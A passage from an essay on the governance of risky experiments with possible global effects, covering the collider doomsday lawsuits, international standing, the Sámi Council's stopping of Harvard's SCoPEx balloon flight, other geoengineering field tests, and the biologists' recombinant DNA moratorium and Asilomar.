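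Goodin therefore preferred public duties to personal guardians. A legislature could specify what the state must and must not do to later generations, and appoint a commissioner to complain when the state fails. A majority could still overrule or abolish the commissioner, but Goodin would call that undemocratic, since it would deprive affected interests of their only protection. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block a decision. A commissioner of this kind would also have to decide what later generations would want from a risky experiment, since they might inherit its benefits.

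Tännsjö argued in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out of a decision does not breach the all affected principle. If he is right, the case for protecting them must rest on something other than their claim to a say.

An undemocratic government speaks for its citizens abroad but may not care what they think. A dictator's interest in survival may match his subjects' well enough, since a catastrophe that killed them would probably kill him too. Their interests diverge when the harm would fall on a province he neglects, or when the experiment would strengthen his army. Terry Macdonald, writing about multinational companies in the volume on the all-affected principle, argues that communities whose governments serve the companies may bypass those governments and take part directly in regulating the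 companies. The same reasoning would support consulting people under a dictatorship about a global experiment, perhaps by drawing participants by lot. Their government could still censor what they know and punish what they say, so their answers would be weaker evidence than a free public debate. Exiles can speak more freely, but nobody chose them to represent the people still living there.

### What might go wrong in a collider

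Goodin would like a worldwide tier of government, limited to matters that cross borders, in which everyone has a vote. No such tier exists, so people who feared the Large Hadron Collider went to national courts.

The Large Hadron Collider sends beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii, alleging that this might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. The collisions might produce a killer strangelet, the danger that physicists had considered at Brookhaven. A microscopic black hole might pull in the matter around it and keep growing. Or the collisions might make a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which would set off a runaway reaction.

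The physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years at energies up to and beyond the collider's without destroying the Earth. The comparison is imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep much of the ray's speed and could pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes. If such black holes could destroy a star, these stars should not have survived. Standard theory also predicts that any black hole this small would evaporate at once.

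Physicists used the same reasoning to quantify the risk from the earlier collider at Brookhaven. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, and it has survived them for 4.5 billion years. From this, one group derived upper limits on the risk of a strangelet catastrophe, from one in a hundred thousand to two in a hundred billion, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were. Another group used the observed rate of exploding stars, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a loophole in that argument. If strangelets lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made at Brookhaven could still destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to leave a visible trace.

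Kent thought the theoretical arguments might well be enough, but he objected to the conclusions physicists drew from their risk limits. The group that used exploding stars put its upper limit on the risk at two in a hundred million over ten years, and wrote that this made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is fifty million ten-year runs, which at that limit would give one expected destruction of the Earth. Kent also compared the limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which ruled out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole human population would require a risk below about one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, even if future lives counted for nothing.

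Kent wanted society to settle the limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to bring in experts with no stake in the result. He held that policy on catastrophe should follow majority opinion, which nobody had properly investigated.

### Sancho v. US Department of Energy

Sancho and Wagner relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before they take it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed the suit because American involvement in the collider was too small to qualify. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. The court had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the plaintiffs had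 standing. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but that Congress had not passed the Act to bring it into federal court. She quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that such disagreements belong in the political process, although American voters did not control CERN either.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on the different ground of standing, but in an unpublished memorandum, which is not binding precedent.

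According to Tan's summary, the government argued in the lower court that Sancho lacked standing because the collider could harm him only by destroying the whole world, which would not be an injury personal to him. In a brief on appeal, described by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates also argued that the claim involved no particularized injury.

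To sue under American law, a plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete and particular to her, so that courts don't become a forum for general complaints about the government. A person who says only that officials are breaking the law has the same complaint as every other citizen. But someone who might be killed has a complaint about her own life, and she loses no less if her neighbours die too. In 1973 the Supreme Court said that people can have standing even when many others share their injury, because otherwise "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". In 2007 it let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gas emissions, although climate change harms everyone, because the state was losing its own coastline.

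The low probability is a more serious obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed an environmental group to challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was about one in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the court could expect two or more of them to fall ill. A risk of global catastrophe can have a similar expected number of victims, but the most likely number of deaths is zero, so a court could not expect anyone to be harmed. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to grant standing on the statistical likelihood that some member of a large organisation would suffer harm. Mank (2010) examined how far that ruling would restrict later plaintiffs, having argued elsewhere that courts should ask whether there is a realistic threat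 of harm. Even under Mank's test, a judge would have to decide how realistic a one-in-a-million threat is when everyone faces it. The judge could not wait for a more definite injury if that injury would also destroy the court.

Even if a plaintiff has standing, an American judge asked to halt a project before trial weighs, among other things, the harm to each side and the plaintiff's chance of winning. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argued that this method starts to break down when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. If the judge multiplies an almost unlimited loss by any probability above zero, the plaintiff wins, as would anyone else who alleged a doomsday risk, but if the judge demands solid proof first, a true warning could be rejected. Johnson proposed that judges who cannot check the physics should examine the people and institutions behind the safety assessment,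 including what they stand to gain from a favourable answer. A court can do that without deciding whether black holes evaporate, and it would address Kent's complaint about experts with a stake.

### The German decision

CERN is immune from the courts of its member states, so a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, asked German courts to make the German government use its position in the organisation to limit the collider's energy. She relied on the German constitution's protection of life and physical integrity. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint, finding it inadmissible because she had not substantiated it.

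In reaching that result, the judges wrote that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. For a scientific project, the possibility of an apocalyptic event must be practically excluded, as far as science and technology can tell. If experts seriously discuss such an event, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the activity itself. Nobody can prove that an experiment will have no surprising effects, so citizens have to accept some uncertainty, but only what remains once reasonable doubt has been excluded.

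The judges objected that the complainant had given no coherent account of how the danger would arise, not that everyone else faced the same danger. Some of the mechanisms she proposed had never been published or even worked out in theory, and she could not make up for this by demanding that the government disprove them. She had to give a coherent account however great the feared harm, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

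The court held that the government may rely on established scientific knowledge, and that judges should not replace the government's assessment with their own. It left open whether Germany's duty to protect its people extends to dangers created by an international organisation it belongs to.

This approach suits a global risk better than the American one because the test is whether the danger is credible, not whether it singles out the claimant. Everyone has the right to complain, but few members of the public could give the scientifically competent warning it requires without help from specialists, and in particle physics most specialists work in the field whose experiments are in question.

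### When one state sues on behalf of all

States can bring claims that individuals cannot, but traditionally they had to show an injury of their own. In 1966 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, rejected a case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, because neither had a sufficient legal interest of its own. Four years later, in the *Barcelona Traction* case, the court recognised that a state owes some obligations, known as *erga omnes* ("towards all"), to the international community as a whole, and that every state has a legal interest in them. The court's examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery.

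Australia and New Zealand soon tried the idea in court against a physical danger. France had been exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, and in 1973 both countries sued. Australia complained that fallout was landing on its territory without its consent, which injured Australia directly. It also claimed that all states had a right to be free of atmospheric nuclear tests. In June 1973 the court told France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, refused to appear, and tested again that year and the next.

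In December 1974 the court decided by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to rule on. French leaders had publicly announced the end of atmospheric testing, and the court held that their statements legally bound France. It did not decide whether the tests had been lawful, or whether Australia could sue on everyone's behalf. Judge Federico de Castro, who dissented, would have let Australia complain about fallout on its own soil, but thought it had no right to speak for the international community. When France prepared to test underground in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The judges refused because the original dispute had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

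The *Nuclear Tests* cases are therefore weak support for a general right to challenge global risks. Later decisions, however, have strengthened the idea behind Australia's broader claim. In 2022, for example, the court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no special injury.

The court went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. It found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system and the rest of the environment under customary law, which binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. It also found that they owe this duty *erga omnes* (to all states), so a state that has suffered no particular damage may demand that another stop a breach. A state can also be responsible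 for failing to regulate private companies, so the billionaire's government could not excuse itself on the ground that he owned the gun. The judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting these duties, which gives future people some weight in the law, although nobody represents them in court.

The opinion concerned greenhouse gases, but the duty to prevent environmental harm is older and broader, so a state could plausibly invoke it against a large experiment on the atmosphere. Applying it to a collider or an engineered virus would take more argument. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing harm across borders that cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Under these articles, the state responsible for such an activity should notify and consult the states likely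 to be affected. Those states have standing but no veto, because if the talks fail, the state responsible may still authorize the activity as long as it takes their interests into account.

Enforcement is still weak. The climate opinion is not binding, the Commission's articles are not a treaty, and the court can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the court ruled that this condition applies even to obligations owed to everyone. France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in January 1974, before its last atmospheric tests.

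## The Sámi Council's refusal of the Harvard balloon test

The Sámi Council objected to the Harvard balloon flight in a letter on 24 February 2021, without going to court, and the flight was called off five weeks later. No law gave the council the power to stop the launch, and the balloon would have carried no particles. The letter combined a complaint about Sámi land with a judgment about a technology that could affect the whole planet, and whether the council was entitled to get its way depends on which of these objections we consider.

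### From the plan to the cancellation

The Sámi number between 70,000 and 100,000 and live in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and on Russia's Kola peninsula. The Sámi Council, founded in 1956, is an umbrella organisation for Sámi associations in all four countries, according to *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (2023) by the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse. Esrange Space Center, where the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation launches rockets and balloons, is in the Sámi homeland, nearly 50 kilometres east of Kiruna.

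The Keutsch Group chose Esrange because it wanted to recover its equipment, and no American operator could offer an early-summer launch in 2021 with a landing on land. The Swedish company calculated from past winds that the balloon would come down where very few people live, which the group counted as a safety advantage. But sparsely populated land in northern Sweden is often reindeer pasture. At a webinar the council co-hosted that June, the writer Naomi Klein compared the search for remote test sites to *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that treated inhabited land as belonging to nobody.

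Nobody had asked the Sámi about the project. According to *Dimming the midnight sun*, the council first heard of it in February 2021 from Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network, an American campaign group, and from the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies. By then the researchers had an agreement with the Swedish company and had asked their advisory committee for a decision by 15 February. The council, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and Greenpeace wrote jointly to the committee and sent copies to the company and the Swedish government.

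*Dimming the midnight sun* suggests that the researchers may have kept quiet in the hope that the Sámi would not notice. Neglect seems more likely, since the team had published its plans. Risse reports that the agreement left it to the Swedish company to avoid offending local people. Harvard had also set up the advisory committee late and for an experiment in the United States, as one member recalled in Talati (2024), *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*. This does not excuse the researchers, but it suggests that no one was clearly responsible for asking the Sámi.

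In a statement of 31 March quoted by the Harvard Crimson, the company said it still thought the project suited its mission, but after talks with experts, stakeholders and the advisory committee it had decided against the flight "in agreement with Harvard". Risse writes that the Swedish government ordered the company to cancel. The quoted statement mentions no order, but the company is state-owned and could hardly have ignored the government's wishes. The committee meanwhile recommended suspending all test flights in Sweden until it had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people. MIT Climate's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021) called this "an unexpected move", which the researchers said they fully supported.

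### What the letter stopped

The letter was clearly a main cause of the cancellation. David Keith, who led the project with Frank Keutsch, later said that "if it is Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed". *Dimming the midnight sun* quotes the remark as evidence that the Sámi had in effect gained the veto that Indigenous peoples have sought for decades over mines and similar projects.

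That veto depended on how much Harvard and the Swedish company cared about their reputations. Sámi herders also objected to the Storheia wind farm in Norway, and The Arctic Institute's *Sámi Council Resistance to SCoPEX Highlights the Complex Questions Surrounding Geoengineering* (2021) notes that the project went ahead anyway. In October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court held that the licence violated the herders' rights, but the turbines kept operating. The herders had a better legal case than the council and more to lose, but unlike the council, they did not stop the project they opposed.

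The council's part in ending the whole Harvard project is harder to establish, because the project continued for three years after the flight was cancelled. In June 2021 the council asked Harvard to shut it down, in a letter that more than thirty other Indigenous organisations signed. Harvard had not replied publicly by August 2023, according to Risse. Talati (2025) writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that the researchers considered moving the experiment to the United States. Keith left for the University of Chicago in 2023, and that August the team told the committee that it had suspended work. In March 2024 Shaw and Stock announced on Harvard's behalf, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

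The researchers gave different reasons for stopping. Keutsch told Scientific American, in *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from climate activists, according to Frumkin and Peng's *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*. Jinnah and Dove's history of the field's governance, *Solar radiation management* (2025), mentions technical issues as well as problems with public engagement. Sikina Jinnah had co-chaired the advisory committee, and she and some other members thought the engagement plans needed more work before they could recommend a flight, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024).

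The Sámi Council's objection stopped the Swedish flight and made any later one harder to arrange, but the researchers ended the project themselves. The council welcomed the end of the project and hoped it would set a precedent for respecting Indigenous views. Its value as a precedent is limited because Harvard never said that it needed Sámi consent, and the university continues to study solar geoengineering.

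Campaigners also credit Indigenous people with stopping an earlier plan near Tucson, Arizona. The Indigenous Environmental Network quotes an organiser saying that traditional guardians of O'otham sacred sites had refused consent. The Keutsch Group doesn't mention this in its account of its move to Sweden, and says that Raven Aerostar, an American balloon company, had cancelled an agreement because the company could no longer obtain launch services. The two accounts may concern different flights, so the Arizona refusal is weaker evidence than the Swedish one.

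### Consent under the UN Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Its standard of free, prior and informed consent means, roughly, that a people agrees without pressure, before the decision, and with a proper understanding of what it is agreeing to. Three articles bear on the balloon:

- Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples. States must consult them in good faith, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent".
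- Article 32 applies nearly the same formula to the approval of "any project affecting their lands or territories and other resources".
- Article 29 is stricter. States must ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without the people's consent.

Governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about whether "in order to obtain" amounts to a veto. When Sweden voted for the Declaration, its delegate told the Assembly that article 19 gave no collective right of veto. The drafting history supports that reading. A 1994 draft would have let Indigenous peoples require states to obtain their consent before approving projects on their lands, but the final text requires states only to consult them with the aim of obtaining it. The drafters kept the stronger rule for hazardous waste and for moving people off their land, which suggests that they chose the weaker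 wording deliberately.

The opposing argument is that consent means little if the people asked can't withhold it. A government that consults people to get their agreement, doesn't get it and goes ahead anyway has treated their answer as a formality. The Arctic Institute warns that consultation often becomes a box-ticking exercise in which officials merely share information, and it sets out an alternative reading that gives the people concerned part of the power to decide.

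James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, proposed a middle position in 2009. He denied that article 19 gives a general veto, but held that the more a measure would affect a people's life or territory, the stronger the presumption against proceeding without its consent. This reading fits the text best, since it explains why the Declaration is strictest about toxic waste and forced removal. On Anaya's reading, a mine that destroyed a herd's winter pasture would need the herders' agreement in practice, but the authorities could probably allow one balloon flight despite Sámi objections if they had consulted the Sámi properly.

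But nobody had consulted the Sámi, so the plan fell short even on Sweden's preferred reading if the flight counts as a project affecting Sámi land. The duty falls on states, and Harvard is a private university, but the Swedish state owned the company that had agreed to launch the balloon. Article 29 is less relevant because the balloon would have carried nothing hazardous. The Declaration is also not a treaty, and Sweden had no general law on consulting the Sámi until March 2022, when an act began to require the government and its agencies to do so.

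It is also unclear whether the council was the right body to ask. The Declaration refers to a people's "own representative institutions". Sweden's Sámi elect a parliament, while the council represents associations across four countries. An association can object on its members' behalf, but it would need a stronger mandate to give or refuse consent for a whole people.

### A claim about land and a claim about the world

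In *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), the Sámi Council objected that the project had entered into no dialogue with the Swedish government, its authorities, Swedish researchers, civil society or the Sámi people, in that order. The council found no acceptable reason to conduct the project "either in Sweden or elsewhere", and demanded that work on the technology stop until there was "full, global consensus" that it was acceptable. It did not base its case on the Declaration, and the document never mentions free, prior and informed consent. Goldtooth, not the council, invoked the right to consent at the June webinar.

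The claim about land is easier to defend. A people can refuse a use of its territory without proving danger, just as a property owner can refuse a use of her property without showing that it would cause damage. An owner can also allow some uses and refuse others, so it doesn't matter that balloons had flown from Esrange since 1974 and the council's letter objected to none of them. The comparison is weak on ownership, because Swedish law recognises the herders' right to graze reindeer over large areas but doesn't thereby make them owners of the land. The council was speaking about its people's own home if one accepts the Declaration's view of Indigenous territory, but its objection is closer to a neighbour's if one goes by Swedish property law.

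On either view, the claim covers only the Sámi homeland, so the Sámi could use it to stop a balloon flight in Kiruna but not in New Mexico.

The worldwide claim rests instead on pathway risk, which the Sámi share with everyone else. Their objection may deserve extra weight because they are especially exposed to climate change. The Arctic is warming faster than the rest of the world, and midwinter thaws already leave an icy crust over the pasture, which forces herders to buy emergency fodder. But that exposure is also a reason to want research into cooling, and other exposed peoples may weigh the dangers differently. Neither the shared risk nor their exposure entitles the Sámi to decide for everyone else.

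A demand for full consensus would give every people on Earth a veto. *Dimming the midnight sun*, which is sympathetic to the council, calls this an "impossibly high bar" and warns that it could lead others to exclude the Sámi from later talks. But the group of African states at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly also cited the lack of a full global consensus among its reasons for concern about the technology, according to Jinnah and Dove. The same group proposed a scientific body with balanced regional membership to advise on it. An objector who asks for such a body wants a decision that people could reach, whereas insisting on unanimity amounts in practice to a refusal.

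Risse offers a more ambitious reason to listen to the council. People alive today decide how much climate risk to pass on, and they are tempted to favour themselves because future people can't object. He thinks the best available correction is to consider the whole range of human thought about nature, especially traditions that reject the outlook that caused the crisis. He doesn't claim that Indigenous peoples speak for future people, or think that hearing them means obeying them. He thinks Harvard should have told the council that it respectfully disagreed, and then found another site.

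In his proposal, Risse accepts the claim about land but rejects the claim to decide for the world. This seems right, but it is hard to put into practice. The next suitable site may also be Indigenous land, as it apparently was near Tucson, and the council's allies had said they did not want such tests in any ecosystem anywhere. His argument also relies on the idea that Indigenous peoples broadly share a view of nature. He admits that this simplifies a great deal, and some Indigenous groups have agreed to experiments of this general type.

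### Two experiments with local consent

In 2012 a company belonging to Old Massett, a Haida village on the islands of Haida Gwaii in western Canada, put roughly a hundred tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. The iron was supposed to feed plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. Russ George, an American entrepreneur, had promoted the scheme by raising the prospect of selling carbon credits. Old Massett's band council, its local government, had approved it. The islands' other band council had not, and many Haida thought the approval did not reflect majority opinion and the promoters had acted in bad faith.

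So it was doubtful that the approval counted even as Haida consent. The iron went into the open ocean, where currents and fish carry the effects to other people's waters. Even if both councils had agreed and every islander had voted in favour, they could have waived only their own objections to the risk. Likewise, Sámi consent to the Kiruna test would have settled the complaint about their land, but not everyone else's worry about the technology.

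An experiment on the Great Barrier Reef in 2020 went better. Australian researchers sprayed fine droplets of seawater into the air to test whether brighter clouds could shade and cool the coral. They first asked the Manduburra, the local Indigenous organisation representing traditional owners of the land and water, who consented and sent an observer. The observer welcomed joint work to protect the reef and liked that the method used no chemicals. The ETC Group, which had helped alert the Sámi Council to the Harvard flight, attacked the reef experiment as risky without mentioning the Manduburra's agreement, which suggests that it invokes Indigenous consent only when this supports its case against the technology.

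*Dimming the midnight sun* infers from these cases that Indigenous peoples have considerable power to confer or deny legitimacy. That is plausible for legitimacy in the descriptive sense, since the consent made the reef test look acceptable and the refusal made the balloon look like an intrusion. But three cases can't show how much asking for consent mattered, because the tests also differed in other ways. For example, the reef experiment offered something to the people asked, whose waters it might help protect, while the Harvard flight offered the herders nothing in particular.

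### One committee for one experiment

Harvard had set up its advisory committee in 2019 to recommend whether the experiment should proceed, and on what conditions. The only precedent for governing an outdoor test of this kind was in Britain, where a project to spray water from a tethered balloon had to satisfy an independent panel on five criteria. The project's leader cancelled the test before the balloon flew, partly because of a patent dispute.

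Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the Harvard committee for part of its life, described its work in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. The review had four parts:

- finances, including conflicts of interest
- technical and scientific merit, including safety
- compliance with the law
- engagement with society

(Some accounts list safety separately, for a total of five.) The committee could only advise Harvard's vice provost for research, but the researchers had promised not to fly without the committee's approval, so it could effectively veto the Swedish test.

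The Sámi Council objected that Harvard had appointed the committee itself and that almost all the members were American citizens or residents, with nobody from Sweden. By 2024 the members included Leonard Nurse of Barbados and Masahiro Sugiyama of Japan. A more varied membership would have brought in other views without changing who made the final decision. In its principles of engagement, the committee told researchers to start early, to include social scientists, not to assume what a community would worry about, and to plan how to respond. A team could follow all four principles and still launch over a community's refusal. Talati (2025) separates engagement that helps to design the research from engagement that seeks a people's consent, and thinks one experiment may need both.

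The public consultation in Sweden never took place. Risse reports that the Harvard team contacted the council after the letter and found it unresponsive. *Dimming the midnight sun* offers a likely reason. Indigenous peoples tend to say no early when they are in doubt, because they have often found that a consultation informs them of something already decided and that a project is easiest to stop before anyone has spent much money on it.

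The researchers had their own complaint about engagement. The council's letter attributes to them the principle that one project should not have to answer for the whole technology, quoting their comments on the committee's draft plan. (*Dimming the midnight sun* attributes it to the draft itself.) They wrote that other fields had not had to settle who should decide on a technology's use before doing experiments, and that this field would have to stop if it had to do so.

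The researchers were right that a balloon carrying two kilograms of chalk is a poor occasion for deciding how humanity should manage the climate, and that a small research team can't organise that debate. The council replied that the debate had to come first, in a more representative forum than Harvard's committee. No such forum exists. Talati (2025) wrote that no international body was able and willing to govern this research, and governments at the 2024 Environment Assembly could not agree even to study options for a public collection of information about it. Without a forum, either the debate or the experiment is postponed indefinitely, depending on whether the researchers' principle or the council's is followed. Until some public body takes up the wider question, people will put it to whoever announces a test, because they have nobody else to ask.

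Other scientists think small tests need no special treatment. MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) points out that environmental scientists already release substances outdoors when a test meets a reasonable safety standard. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) proposes judging tests by their rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency, through a process within the research community. These are sensible criteria for deciding whether an experiment is worth doing, but they don't establish who may permit it, and they would not have required anyone to contact the Sámi.

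The committee's members drew a different lesson in Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, where they called for standard rules, or a central body, before anyone designs an experiment. They described governing one experiment at a time as "extremely challenging" and would do it only where nothing better exists. Bedsworth attributed some of the difficulty to the committee's late start. The project was already several years old, so the committee could not influence the early choices, and outsiders suspected that Harvard had created it to justify them. Bedsworth also said that the committee and the researchers were unsure which of them should lead public engagement.

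### Outdoor tests since 2024

Bedsworth's greatest worry was that scientists would learn to be less open. One of the project's lead investigators had said that if they did it again, "we won't be open in the same way". In *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, the economist Gernot Wagner, a former director of Harvard's geoengineering programme, told Temple that if responsible researchers stop, they leave the field to others.

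In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington was less open about its experiment. From the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, it began spraying sea salt to test equipment for brightening clouds. The organisers had checked that the work was legal, and according to Jinnah and Dove, city staff had given permission at first. But the organisers kept the details quiet for fear that critics would stop them, and planned to engage the public once the spraying had begun. Local officials and residents learned the full scope of the experiment only after it had started. The city, the ship's landlord, said the spraying broke the lease and ordered a halt, and in June the council voted unanimously against letting it resume. Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024)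 quotes a speaker at the council meeting who complained that the organisers had avoided public scrutiny until the experiment was already running.

Alameda's council had a firmer basis than the Sámi Council for stopping a test, because it was elected and controlled the site. But its authority was just as local, and the researchers could have moved the spraying to another harbour.

Mexico's government, which has authority over a whole country, announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit large-scale solar geoengineering. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released balloons of sulfur dioxide in Baja California, and the government objected partly because the company had consulted nobody. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Jinnah and Dove trace that law and similar bills to the false belief that aircraft already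 spray chemicals in secret. An elected legislature may have the right to forbid such tests even when it is mistaken about the facts, but its mistake gives nobody else a reason to agree with the ban.

Britain has gone furthest towards public approval. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government launched in 2023, is funding 22 geoengineering projects, five of them with small outdoor experiments. An independent committee, on which Talati sits, oversees these projects but not research funded by others. Because ARIA is a public body, it answers to elected politicians, and citizens can request its environmental records. Some prominent scientists have attacked it for funding outdoor tests at all, and its openness lets them do so before the work is finished.

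Stardust, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, is outside any such arrangement. It is developing a reflective particle that it plans to patent. The company had raised $75 million and wanted governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In 2024 its consultant Janos Pasztor, a former UN official, advised it to be as transparent as possible, seek outside review and consider making its intellectual property freely available. Stardust welcomed the advice, but at the end of 2025 Talati wrote that the company had published no peer-reviewed research, had no outside oversight and had released no information about its outdoor work. Harvard had announced its flight six months ahead, which gave the Sámi Council time to object. People living near a Stardust test would not have known when or where it would take place,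 and would have had no committee to write to.

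## Scientists' own moratoria on recombinant DNA and mirror life

Researchers can also stop a risky experiment themselves, before any council or committee objects. Biologists have done this twice on a large scale. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, and since 2024 many of them have tried to prevent anyone from building a mirror organism. Both times, some of the people who best understood the danger gave up work they wanted to do. Their restraint doesn't by itself entitle them to decide when the work can go ahead, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, insisted on making that decision for itself.

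### A letter from eleven biologists

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg in alarm because escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted other scientists, found that none could rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

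By 1973 one laboratory's restraint was no longer enough, because many others would soon be able to splice foreign DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to do it. After Boyer described the work at a conference that June, participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

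The committee's letter appeared in *Science* in July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They urged caution, but not a halt, in putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and called for an international meeting to discuss what to do next.

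No law backed the request to pause the experiments, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The signatories needed no authority to give up their own experiments and ask colleagues to do the same, and a colleague who disagreed could have refused. The pause might delay a medicine, but it exposed nobody to a new danger. Restarting the work would mean accepting a risk on behalf of laboratory cleaners, neighbours and, if the worst fears were right, everyone else.

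### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg and four colleagues organised it and chose the guests. About 140 people came. Most were molecular biologists, a few were lawyers, and roughly a third came from abroad. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Nobody represented laboratory technicians, environmental groups or the towns where the laboratories stood. Science for the People, a group of left-wing researchers, sent an open letter asking for the people most at risk to have a part in the decision.

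The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so the participants discussed only whether the experiments were safe, and they disagreed about that. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be liable if their work hurt somebody, which made strict rules more attractive. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the next morning all but a handful of participants voted for it.

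The participants had agreed to match each kind of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A scientist could work with frog DNA in a low-level laboratory, using the safest bacteria then available. DNA from a mammal was more likely to carry something that could infect people, so it required a moderate-level laboratory and specially disabled bacteria. They also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

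Some participants expected the disabled bacteria to be ready within weeks, but the microbiologist Roy Curtiss needed about a year to make a strain of *E. coli* that depended on nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory.

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines and made it stricter in several respects. It named the physical containment levels P1 to P4. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

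### "They were making it in private"

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, praised the biologists in May 1975 for thinking about the consequences of their work, but called their effort inadequate. He said that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the question went far beyond their technical competence, and that they were making public policy "in private".

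Kennedy's complaint is weak against the pause, which anyone may join, but strong against the restart. The people at Asilomar knew most about the danger, but many also wanted to do the experiments, and none had been elected or appointed to accept a risk for anyone else. The phrase "in private" is a little unfair, since newspapers covered the result in detail, but the journalists could only watch, and the public learned about the decision after the vote.

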